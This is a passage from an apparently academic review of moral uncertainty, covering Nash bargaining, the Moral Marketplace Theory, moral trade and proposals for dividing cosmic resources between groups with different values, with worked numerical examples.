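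Greaves and Cotton-Barratt isolate this attitude with a small case in which two theories are equally likely, as are two states of the world. The first act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the state determines which theory gets the 2. The second act scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. If the theories' scales are comparable, MEC ranks the acts equally, since both average 1.5. The Nash rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0) ranks the first act higher, because its expected score is 1.5 on both theories. This gives it a credence-weighted product of 1.5, compared with about 1.41 for the second act.

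The rule can justify dividing a charitable budget. James is choosing between a poverty charity and an animal welfare charity and does not know how to weigh animal suffering against human poverty. One theory strongly favours the poverty charity, and the other strongly favours the animal welfare charity. Both theories treat value as linear, so the last pound given to a charity does as much good as the first. If James gives the poverty charity a share *s* of the budget, the theories' gains over the worst point are proportional to *s* and 1 − *s* respectively. The rule then sets *s* equal to his credence in the theory that favours the poverty charity, so at 60 per cent credence he gives that charity 60 per cent of the money. Under MEC, he would give everything to one charity unless the two tied.

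Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that recommending a split doesn't count in favour of bargaining, even though many donors feel strongly drawn to splitting. Suppose James instead tosses a coin weighted 60 to 40 and gives the whole budget to the winner. The first theory's expected gain is 0.6 of the maximum and the second's is 0.4, as under the split, so the rule ranks the coin and the split equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. The rule protects each theory from a low *expected* score, and an act that is a wild gamble according to every theory can have the same expected scores as one that is safe according to every theory.

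They think MEC handles the case better. Perhaps extra money does less and less good on James's theories, in which case MEC can recommend splitting too, or perhaps splitting is no better than picking one charity and the intuition is mistaken. They also consider the defence that if thousands of donors like James toss coins, the charities' totals will be very close to a proportional split. But their first question is what one uncertain person should do, and this defence solves a coordination problem among donors.

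The coin toss also shows that the Nash rule differs from every version of MEC. At equal credences, giving everything to either charity has a product of zero, so the rule ranks the two gifts equally, but it ranks a fair toss between them above both. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat this violation as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to MEC has to break some axiom of expected utility theory.

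### Choosing the disagreement point

Nearly every example so far has used each theory's worst point as the disagreement point, but other choices are possible. The disagreement point rules out any option that some theory likes less than disagreement, and it gives a stronger bargaining position to a theory that would lose little if bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for it.

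The worst point can combine scores from different options, so the agent may be unable to bring it about. The random dictator point is the proportional lottery over the theories' favourite options. A third kind of candidate comes from outside the theories, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

In the three-option example, suppose the first theory has credence 0.9 and the second 0.1. Suppose also that doing nothing scores 0 on the first theory and 0.5 on the second, so that inaction favors the second. The Nash rule then gives the following deals.

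| Disagreement point | Its scores | Score of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst point | (0, 0) | (0.90, 0.23) |
| Random dictator | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.11) |
| Doing nothing | (0, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.68) |

The second theory has a tenth of the credence in every row, but it is about a tenth satisfied in one row and about two thirds satisfied in another. It does badly under the random dictator point because credence counts twice, in the exponents and in each theory's expected outcome if bargaining fails. It does well under the third point because it is already half satisfied without an agreement, which strengthens its bargaining position.

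No fact settles what the disagreement point between moral theories is, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever point makes the model's advice satisfactory. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens one kind of argument for bargaining, because attractive verdicts used to choose the disagreement point are not independent evidence that the agent ought to bargain.

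### Property rights for theories

Another way to fix the disagreement point is to start from ownership of resources. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an essay for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant (2022) asks the uncertain person to imagine dividing herself into sub-agents, each fully committed to one moral theory. Each sub-agent receives a share of her money and time in proportion to her credence in its theory, and can spend that share separately or make deals with the others.

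In one of Plant's cases, a donor has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, which she thinks prioritises preventing existential catastrophe. Her other 40 per cent is in a person-affecting view, on which there is value in making people happy but none in creating happy people. This view favours relieving poverty. Neither theory's sub-agent can offer the other a better deal than spending its own share of the money on its own priority, so she splits her donations 60 to 40.

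In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd develops the same idea as an economic model. Lloyd starts from the claim that moral uncertainty about how to use resources is partly a problem of scarcity. A donor with unlimited money could give each theory's preferred charity as much as it could use, and her uncertainty about where to give would no longer matter. Societies often deal with scarcity by assigning property and allowing trade, and Lloyd proposes doing the same for moral theories.

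Trade can produce more interesting results than simply splitting resources between theories. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is choosing both a career and where to donate. One of her moral theories holds that the world most needs people like her to do climate research, while the other holds that it most needs donations to global health. Each theory starts with a share of her working hours and of her wealth. The climate theory might then buy some of the other theory's hours, paying with its savings and the wages from the research. Kathleen would spend part of her working life on climate research and the rest in a better-paid job, and all her donations would go to global health. If the research required a full-time career, the climate theory might be unable to afford all the hours, and the trade would not happen.

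Lloyd also objects to the Nash rule as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use it. Suppose a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. If both theories treat value as linear in money, the rule gives health 60 per cent of the budget, whether the disagreement point is the worst point or the random dictator. But suppose the health theory is risk-averse and values a donation by its square root. On that theory, 36 per cent of the budget for certain is as good as a 60 per cent chance of all of it. The rule now gives health only half the money with the random dictator point, and about 43 per cent with the worst point. A human negotiator who fears a breakdown may well settle for less, but Lloyd sees no reason why a moral theory's attitude to risk should reduce the money its favoured charity receives.

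Lloyd replaces the Nash rule with one that uses only rankings, to cover theories that do not rank gambles by expected value. The new rule first discards any outcome that some theory ranks below disagreement, and any outcome for which there is an alternative that at least one theory ranks higher and none ranks lower. It then selects the remaining outcome whose lowest position in any theory's ranking is highest. With three outcomes, one that every theory ranks first or second beats one that some theory ranks last. This rule can handle almost any theory, but it ignores how strongly a theory prefers one outcome to another. It also violates Nash's fourth condition, because adding several near-copies of one outcome can move the others down the rankings and change which is selected.

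Plant also worried that sub-agents might obstruct moral inquiry. If a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory expects more study to reduce it to 50, the sub-agent for that theory has reason to oppose the study. Lloyd answers that each sub-agent is certain of its own theory and so expects any reliable inquiry to vindicate it. In Lloyd's example, two sub-agents would otherwise settle for a compromise that each scores at 900, while each scores its own favourite option at 1,000. Both would therefore sacrifice up to 100 units of choiceworthiness to consult an infallible oracle, which is also the maximum under MEC. This is odd because the agent herself knows that at least one of the two sub-agents is wrong about what the oracle will reveal.

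Perhaps the most serious objection Lloyd considers is that a theory's stakes do not affect its share. Suppose the agent moves all her credence in one theory to a version that ranks everything the same way but treats every moral difference as 100 times larger. This could greatly change what she should do under MEC, but it changes nothing under the property rights approach. Lloyd replies that choiceworthiness cannot be compared across theories, so there is no fact about relative stakes to take into account. Anyone who accepts even a few such comparisons will think that the approach discards relevant information, and that the Nash rule does too, since it is equally insensitive to scale.

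### The Moral Marketplace Theory

Plant and Lloyd then joined Patrick Kaczmarek to write the paper that introduced the Moral Marketplace Theory. It gives each moral theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to her credence, and it uses the Nash rule to decide which deal the theories make. The disagreement point is the outcome in which every theory spends its own share as it thinks best. (Rethink Priorities' tool uses the name "moral marketplace" for a simpler rule that has no deals.)

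Their first case, Torn Up, concerns Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children is worth five times as much as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming, her expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with *d*, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming. In the marketplace, each theory's share goes to the charity it ranks higher and neither theory can gain from a deal, so the money splits 60 to 40.

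Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the proportional split as the intuitive answer, and they point to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that similarly divided its budget among worldviews. They acknowledge that their theory builds in this answer as a default. The theory therefore shows how proportional giving can fit into a general account of moral uncertainty, but it gives little extra reason to believe that it is right.

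A new option can also easily displace the default split. At 60 to 40, the split is worth 3.4 per dollar on the first theory and 2.6 on the second. If Jane learned of a third charity worth 4 on both theories, an agreement to fund it would be better on both, and both of her original charities would get less money than they had expected.

Procreation is the case, described earlier, in which Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism and ends up funding malaria nets. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her money that go to the fertility programme, the contraception programme and the nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these scores:

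Total utilitarianism: u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory spends its half alone, *f* and *c* are both 0.5 and *m* is 0. The programmes cancel out, so both theories score 0. The Nash rule then maximises u₁ × u₂. This product is highest, at 9, when all the money goes to nets and each theory scores 3.

This result depends on the credences being nearly equal. If Jane has 80 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, the scores without a deal are 6 and −6, and the utilitarian side would do worse with nets alone, which would give it only 3. Plant foresaw such cases and suggested that a theory with £1,000 might prefer to spend it all and accept slight opposition from a theory with £1. But if the money is divisible, both sides can still gain from a smaller deal. When each moves £1 from its own programme into nets, the difference in spending between the two programmes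 stays the same, and the £2 pays for nets. At 80 to 20, the Nash rule puts about 56 per cent of the money into fertility, 44 per cent into nets and nothing into contraception, which raises the scores to about 6.9 and −4.3. All the money goes to nets only when both credences are between about 45 and 55 per cent.

When credences are unequal, the marketplace model also differs from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash rule without exponents, since credence has already set the size of each theory's share. They consider the difference unimportant for their purposes, but in the 80 to 20 case the exponents would raise the fertility programme's share from 56 to 64 per cent. Leaving them out also brings back the counting problem. If Jane divides her utilitarianism into two identical copies with 40 per cent credence each, and each copy bargains separately, the product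 includes the utilitarian gain twice and the programme's share rises from 56 to 60 per cent. A defender of the marketplace could restore the exponents or treat identical theories as one bargainer, but the second option requires a rule for theories that are only nearly identical.

### A theory with nothing to gain

Nets or Wheels tests how much morality can demand of an uncertain person. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks him to donate the money and save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense morality that permits either choice, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Since donating is certain to be permissible and buying the car might be gravely wrong, MEC seems to favor donating even if his credence in Singer's view is small.

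In the marketplace, the Singer representative can give away only its own share. The common-sense representative does not mind whether its share goes to nets or to the car, and the Singer representative has nothing to offer in return for a donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that both outcomes are appropriate in this case, so George may either give everything or donate a fraction equal to his credence in Singer's view and put the rest towards the car. The amount he is required to give therefore rises with his credence that morality is demanding, which many people will find sensible.

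This result comes from the property rights, not the Nash rule. If the common-sense theory is truly indifferent, its gain is zero whatever George does, so the Nash product is zero for every option and cannot rank them. Donating the whole sum would make one theory better off and none worse off, so it is a Pareto improvement on buying the car, and Nash's second axiom would require it. The marketplace avoids this conclusion because its theories trade only when both gain, so an indifferent owner may keep what it has.

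The outcome also depends on what the common-sense representative is indifferent about. Common-sense morality usually treats saving a child as better than buying a car, though it does not require the sacrifice. A representative who cared about what was morally better would donate its share without being asked. To leave George free to buy the car, the representative has to care only about what is permissible, or give weight to George's own interests.

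### Choices that cannot be divided

Many moral choices involve nothing that could be divided into shares for theories to own. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the choice equals the agent's credence in that theory, and let the theories' representatives make deals before the draw. In their example, a quarry is flooding, with giraffes trapped in one shaft and canaries in another. Singer's view counts a canary's life as equal to a giraffe's, while the philosopher Shelly Kagan's counts it as a quarter as valuable. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 on both views, and blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 for Singer and 5 for Kagan. Leaving both shafts open saves some of each species and scores 16 for Singer and 8 for Kagan. At equal credences, a draw without a deal gives expected scores of 15 for Singer and 7.5 for Kagan, so both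 representatives agree to leave the shafts open.

Sometimes there is no deal to make, as when an agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The lottery then leaves a 10 per cent chance that she should push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The authors suggest an alternative in which the agent should do whatever the lottery would most probably select after any deals, so she does not push.

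That is close to Bostrom's imaginary lottery and has the same weakness when no compromise is available. Lloyd's version of the lottery at least fits the treatment of money. If the agent has many indivisible units to allocate, Lloyd proposes a separate draw for each, and as the units become smaller and more numerous, each theory's total approaches its proportional share.

### Two verdicts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. They had two objections: its treatment of moral risk makes the weighted coin as good as the split, and its recommendations can change when the agent considers several choices together instead of one at a time. They thought the best reason to disagree with them was bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism. Their published 2024 paper takes a more neutral position, which Kaczmarek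 and colleagues quote: bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining, arguing that the marketplace supports proportional giving, needs no intertheoretic comparisons, resists fanaticism and leaves people like George some freedom. They think an agent can settle which choices to consider together by asking what she can decide now. They reply to the concern about randomising that their alternative to the lottery always specifies a definite act.

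That reply works for the trolley but is less convincing for James's budget. If both of his theories treat value as linear, then according to each, keeping its share is exactly as good as staking it on the weighted coin. The marketplace splits the money because that is the default when nobody makes a deal. But indifference was enough to make either choice appropriate for George, so by the same reasoning James may toss the coin. Lloyd had noticed that one version of the Nash rule permits such lotteries and was not sure that this was a fault. Anyone who shares that doubt loses one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's two reasons for preferring MEC. If the coin is instead plainly worse than the split, neither bargaining model explains why.

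## Compromise between groups over cosmic resources

The marketplace model treats moral theories as owners who trade with each other, but groups of people, unlike theories, can really own things and keep promises. When two groups disagree about what to do with distant galaxies, each may be able to offer something the other values more than what it gives up in return. There is also a fact about what each group would do if the other refused, though it may be hard to discover.

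### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of its examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight poverty, eats meat and thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to poverty charities and he will become a vegetarian. Paul thinks several hundred extra dollars a year for the poor are well worth the inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

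People can also trade when they flatly disagree about an issue, if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their gifts cancel out, so they both give their money to Oxfam instead.

The two planned gifts needn't be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could redirect $1,000 and he would still give $9,000 to gun control. The two also needn't agree about which campaign is more effective. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then regards the two opposing $1,000 gifts as equivalent to a single gift of $500 to their own side. They should still trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

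Jane's choice of malaria nets had the same structure, but Ord notes an important difference. People who trade have a default, which is what would happen without the trade, and each can refuse any deal worse than the default. He says that moral uncertainty has no analogue, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, and later Kaczmarek and colleagues, had to stipulate one.

Even between friends, it can be hard to know what someone would do without a deal. Victoria needs to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls the first factual trust and the second counterfactual trust. Receipts, deposits and contracts can help with factual trust, but Ord thinks contract law can do nothing for counterfactual trust. In bargaining terms, what Paul would do without a deal is part of the disagreement point, and he may gain by misrepresenting it. Someone who thinks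 animals don't matter might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

There is little practical experience with such compromises between groups. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of voters in different states swap votes. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it went offline before anyone could trade. These examples are therefore weak evidence about how a settlement over galaxies would work.

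### Compromise instead of a fight

Victoria and Paul like each other, but compromise may also make sense for enemies. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, where the winner could impose its values on everything within reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems, including the suffering they contain, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering dramatically, even if this eliminates most wild habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

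The welfarists and ecologists could make a deal instead. The welfarists would eliminate 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They would keep some of everything for the sake of diversity and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that do not suffer. If each side considered this outcome 60 per cent as good as complete victory, each would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

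Both sides can gain without caring about each other's values, because the ecologists value some parts of nature more than others. The welfarists can therefore pursue their own goal while sacrificing relatively little of what the ecologists value. The figure of 60 is only an illustration. If the ecologists cared equally about every insect and every elephant, there might be no deal worth more than 50 to both sides, and the only reason to compromise would be to avoid the losses from a fight.

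If winning is worth 100 to a side and losing is worth 0, a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning would reject any deal worth less than 80 to it. Tomasik concludes that such compromises are necessarily weighted by power, even if that seems unfair. This differs significantly from the moral parliament, where a theory gets delegates because the agent thinks it may be true, because a group gets influence here for its chance of winning, which may not make its values any more plausible.

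One reason rivals might still fight, Tomasik suggests, is that they disagree about the odds. If the ecologists and the welfarists each think they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, both would reject a deal worth 60. Each side also has an incentive to exaggerate its strength.

Some groups might prefer the gamble even if everyone agreed about the odds. Suppose a group thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would then give it only a quarter of the value, so it would rather have an even chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks that such groups are rare. They could still gain from an agreed lottery, which would offer the same odds as the fight without the destruction. Ord suggests a similar lottery for two people who would achieve more by working together but cannot agree on whose project to work on.

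### Dividing the galaxies

The deal described earlier, which gives the Milky Way to a common-sense majority and every other galaxy to total utilitarians, is unusually favourable to compromise because the utilitarians give up almost nothing and the majority gets the one galaxy it needs.

It is less obvious what the utilitarians could offer in return. A majority that is completely indifferent to distant galaxies would lose nothing by giving them up, but it would also have no reason to, like the common-sense representative who saw no reason to give up George's car. The utilitarians could offer their own claim to part of the Milky Way, or help build the common-sense utopia. Forethought compares the utilitarians to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of these coins with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their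 owners would rather have his money.

Forethought identifies several differences between groups that could make trade worthwhile. One group might want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, while another wants to preserve especially beautiful regions. Some people may care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies. Others may want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people alive today, and would give up larger amounts later in exchange. Groups may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced civilisation might be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a group that dislikes risk could sell its claim to that galaxy to a group that doesn't mind it.

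Superintelligent AI systems could make such deals much easier. Forethought suggests that they could write ironclad contracts, search for mutually beneficial arrangements and negotiate with very little time and effort compared with the gains. This would largely solve the problem of factual trust. It is less clear that it would solve the problem of counterfactual trust, because a group would still have reasons to misrepresent what it would do without a deal.

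Trade also requires the right distribution of power. If only a few people have power, the correct moral view may have no representative among them. Under majority rule, the majority may ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. A moral parliament that votes by majority has the same problem.

### Hybrid goods

So far the groups have gained by dividing resources, but they can sometimes gain more by sharing them. A hybrid good is a use of resources that scores high on two values at once. One example is the blissful and wise society described earlier, which scored 0.7 for both groups.

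A hybrid of this kind is useful even when one group is much stronger. Suppose the bliss group owns 90 per cent of the resources and the wisdom group owns 10 per cent. If each puts a tenth of the total into a joint society, the bliss group's score rises from 0.9 to 0.94 and the wisdom group's rises from 0.1 to 0.14. If both values are linear, such a deal is possible whenever the hybrid's two scores add up to more than 1, so a hybrid that scored 0.3 on each value would be worse than keeping the resources separate.

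Tomasik describes a case where only one side can make a product that serves both. One group wants as many paperclips as possible and has twice as much power as a group that wants staples, so a simple power-weighted division gives paperclips two thirds of the resources. If the staple group can make staples with paperclips inside them, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Suppose this design yields half as many paperclips as a dedicated factory would (an invented figure). A staple share of 40 per cent then leaves the paperclip group with 60 plus 20, or 80 per cent of its maximum, compared with 67 per cent under the power-weighted division. The deal therefore depends on what the staple group can offer as well as on each group's power.

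Forethought doubts that hybrids will often help when several groups hold linear values and do not discount the future. The best use of matter on each view is probably very specific, so a single use is very unlikely to come close to the best on two such views. Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. If Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, nothing they could build would satisfy both. Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, could probably make a better deal with either of them.

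This argument is persuasive for groups that want the same resources, but linear value alone does not rule out trade. In one of Tomasik's examples, paperclip makers need planets that contain iron and carbon, while another group needs stars to power simulations of flourishing lives. Both could have linear values and still gain by exchanging planets for stars. The gains would shrink if advanced technology could turn almost any matter into whatever each group wanted, and Forethought's pessimism probably depends most on that assumption.

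### When trade leads to a mostly-great future

If at least a small minority comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it, trade could lead to a mostly-great future, depending on what that view is like. Forethought considers whether the view puts a ceiling on how good the future can be, whether it gives bad things much more weight than good things, and whether it offsets bads against goods before applying the ceiling. Forethought also considers whether groups carry out threats to create things that others think terrible.

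| Correct moral view | Chance of a mostly-great future if groups carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling; offsets bads against goods; bads not especially weighty | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling; offsets bads against goods; bads very weighty | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling; counts goods and bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling; bads not especially weighty | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
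| No ceiling; bads very weighty | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic. If the correct view has a ceiling on value that a small share of cosmic resources can nearly reach, its supporters need only that share. If value is instead linear in resources and its supporters get a tenth of them, they achieve about a tenth of the possible value, unless other groups' projects also happen to be valuable. A mostly-great future would require at least half of the possible value.

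Views that count goods and bads separately have more surprising implications. In a vast civilisation, the value of the goods and the disvalue of the bads may both reach their limits. If the limit on the bads is at least as large as the limit on the goods, the total is then zero or less, however many good things there are. If the bads have no limit, the total may be far below zero.

These are judgements about types of view, and Forethought does not attach probabilities to them. They still support ensuring that views which need very little to be almost fully satisfied get a small share of resources, since nobody knows which view is correct.

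### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay by Nardo (2025), develops the Milky Way deal into a more detailed picture of the future. Mundane values, such as raising children or enjoying parties, need only human-scale resources and concern the near future. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, scale with available resources and give equal weight to all times. Nardo proposes using nearby resources for mundane values and distant ones for exotic values, and suggests that both could then be 99 per cent satisfied.

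The result would be a series of shells around the Earth. People in the innermost shell would live much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people might live for centuries or inhabit virtual worlds. The outermost shells might contain vast numbers of tiny, euphoric minds, or matter arranged for purposes that nobody today could understand.

Nardo gives a small numerical example. Let *x* be the exotic side's share of nearby resources and *y* its share of distant ones. The two sides' scores are:

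Mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

Exotic: x + 100y

Both sides score 50.5 if each gets half of everything, but 100 if the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant. The Nash bargaining solution selects the second division when an even division is the disagreement point.

Both scores in the example are linear, so the gain comes entirely from the two sides wanting resources in different places. The calculation doesn't use the essay's further point that mundane values are satiable. The deal also depends fairly little on how much power each side has. If each side starts with the same share of nearby resources as of distant ones, the Nash rule without exponents still gives the mundane side everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, as long as neither starts with less than about 2 per cent.

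Nardo nonetheless puts the likelihood of such a future at only about 5 per cent. Nardo gets this figure by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75 per cent), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence (50 per cent), that the two sides still want different resources when the division takes place (45 per cent), and that the arrangement lasts (30 per cent). Nardo calls this method naive. If people fixed their values early, for instance, the third and fourth premises would both become more likely, so treating them as independent may make the estimate too low.

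There are several reasons to doubt the third premise. A person with simple tastes might tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, and it might seek distant resources on that person's behalf. People who compete for status may want more galaxies than their neighbours. Long conversations with superintelligent advisers might lead people to stop caring whether something happens on Earth or in a distant simulation.

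Nardo connects this division to moral uncertainty, since one person can hold both mundane and exotic values. Nardo argues that bargaining, a moral parliament, a moral marketplace and MEC with suitably normalised scales would all lead that person to favour a stratified future. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option would not, because with 51 per cent credence in exotic values and 49 per cent in mundane ones, both would give the exotic side everything.

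In the comments, one reader objects that the essay starts with an attractive future and works backwards to arguments for it. The reader also expects a real war over values to end with one winner permanently in control. Nardo agrees that the first criticism is fair.

The reader's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that each side's ideal Earth may be worse than nothing for the other. Some people think that wild nature is full of horrific suffering, while others would find a world managed entirely by AI unbearable. Nardo replies that people who are troubled by wild-animal suffering usually care about its scale, and so should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. This helps if they will accept some suffering nearby in return for preventing much more elsewhere, but Nardo admits to having no good answer for someone who insists that there be no suffering on Earth at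 all. Offering distant galaxies also wouldn't settle a dispute between two religions over the same holy site.

### Compromise without communication

All these deals assume that the parties can talk to each other. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, asks how beings too far apart to ever communicate could compromise. The paper starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who reason alike must each choose, without talking, whether to add $5 to their own winnings or $2 to everyone else's. Each gets $5 if all are selfish and $38 if all cooperate. Because the players reason alike, one player's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will too.

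Oesterheld argues that we may be in a similar position with respect to beings in distant parts of a very large universe, if some of them reason as we do but have different values. Each would do well to promote the others' values when doing so takes little away from its own. Since they can't negotiate, each has to work out the same compromise alone.

The proposed solution is for all the cooperators to try to maximise a single compromise utility function. Oesterheld assumes that if everyone likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise function should rank it at least as high. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the function must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions. This sum has the same form as MEC, with cooperators in place of moral theories.

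The difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each party's values. If everyone favours their own values, they miss some gains. For example, two cooperators in symmetrical positions may each have to choose between a benefit of *x* for themselves and a slightly larger one for the other. Both do better if both always choose the larger benefit, which requires them to give each other's values equal weight to their own.

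To put different utility functions on one scale, Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes. Oesterheld rejects the natural alternative of scoring each person's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, because it can leave some people worse off than if they had never cooperated. For example, a millionaire who gave a beggar's preferences the same weight as her own would spend half her resources on his wishes and get little in return.

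Such weights may not exist. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three people with different tastes share vanilla and strawberry cake, and each person's utility rises in proportion to the cake they eat. Unless there is a tie, maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives each flavour entirely to one person, so at least one of the three gets nothing. MEC showed the same tendency in Jane's case, where the best option was to give her whole fortune to deworming.

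Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to capture all the possible gains from cooperation. Treutlein argues against setting the weights by putting the utility functions on a common scale, because even scaling them to vary equally widely can leave someone worse off than without cooperation. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, partly because its axioms might lead distant reasoners to settle on it independently.

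That objection to common scales depends on what would happen without cooperation. It does not apply in the same way to comparing moral theories by equalising how widely their scores vary because, as Ord pointed out, a theory has no default outcome that a compromise could be worse than.

Groups have a default outcome if they reach no deal, but for distant reasoners it is uncertain what that default is. The obvious candidate is that each group pursues its own values in its own region. Treutlein shows that this can fail when there are more than two parties, because cooperation between two of them may harm a third. In some cases, whenever a deal is better than this default for everyone, some subgroup would do better by leaving it.

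### What happens without a deal

Two of the possible outcomes without a deal closely match models of bargaining under moral uncertainty. If the groups fight, the winner takes everything, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of power, then each group's expected score is the same as in a lottery over the groups' favourite outcomes. This is the random dictator point that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, with power in place of credence. If the groups instead divide the galaxies in proportion to their power and each uses its own share, the result resembles the starting point of the Moral Marketplace Theory. A war that destroyed everything the groups valued would be closer to the worst point.

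A group whose values are linear in resources does equally well, in expectation, from a winner-take-all struggle and from a partition in proportion to each group's chance of winning. Tomasik notes that a risk-neutral group with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything can think of itself as already owning 20 per cent of everything. For other groups, bargaining from the struggle can lead to a different deal than bargaining from the partition.

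Extending an example in Tomasik's appendix shows this. The animal welfarists now have 20 per cent of the power and the deep ecologists 80 per cent. If the welfarists score *W*, the most the ecologists can score is 100 − W²/100. This curve results if, for example, the ecologists' score is proportional to their share of the resources and the welfarists' score is proportional to the square root of theirs. A fifth of the resources then gives the welfarists a score of about 45 out of 100.

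In a winner-takes-all struggle, the expected scores are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. Tomasik applies the Nash rule without exponents, maximising (W − 20) × (20 − W²/100), where W is the welfarists' score. The deal in his table is about (34, 88), and the exact solution is (33.3, 88.9). If the fallback were instead a 20 to 80 division of the resources, the welfarists would have 44.7 and the ecologists 80 without a deal. They would keep that division because no alternative is better for both.

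| Without a deal | Scores without a deal (welfarists, ecologists) | Scores after bargaining | Welfarists' share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | (20, 80) | (33.3, 88.9) | 11% |
| Partition | (44.7, 80) | (44.7, 80) | 20% |

The welfarists have the same power in both rows but get almost twice as many resources in the second. The partition guarantees them a fifth of the resources, which is worth a great deal to them because their first resources matter most. In the struggle, they have an 80 per cent chance of getting nothing and will concede a lot to avoid that risk. If power also sets the exponents in the Nash rule, it counts twice in the first row, and the welfarists' share there falls to about 7 per cent.

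The example also shows that compromise utility functions with different weights can favour different outcomes. The deal in the first row maximises two times the welfarists' score plus three times the ecologists'. The partition maximises a different weighted sum, in which the two scores count almost equally. Both outcomes are efficient, so requiring everyone to maximise the same sum does not determine which one to choose.

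Lloyd objected to a similar effect of risk aversion among moral theories. Between groups, the effect has an ordinary explanation, because people who fear losing everything will settle for less. Whether the groups face a struggle or a partition if negotiations fail depends partly on technology. Nardo suggests that a division of the cosmos is more likely to last if territory is easier to defend than to capture. This would also make a partition the more plausible result of failed negotiations. If attackers had the advantage, a group's share might be worth no more than its chance of winning a war. In this example, the ecologists would gain 8.9 points if both sides bargained under the prospect of a struggle, so they have a reason to resist any earlier agreement that secures the welfarists' fifth.

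## Resource appetite: satiable and linear values in a bargain

The animal welfarists in the last example conceded a lot partly because their first few resources mattered so much more to them than the rest. Values can differ far more than that in how much they gain from extra resources. A value is satiable if a small part of the available resources almost fully realises it, as with the wish for a peaceful and prosperous Earth. It is linear if twice the resources, well used, are always twice as good, as they are for a total utilitarian.

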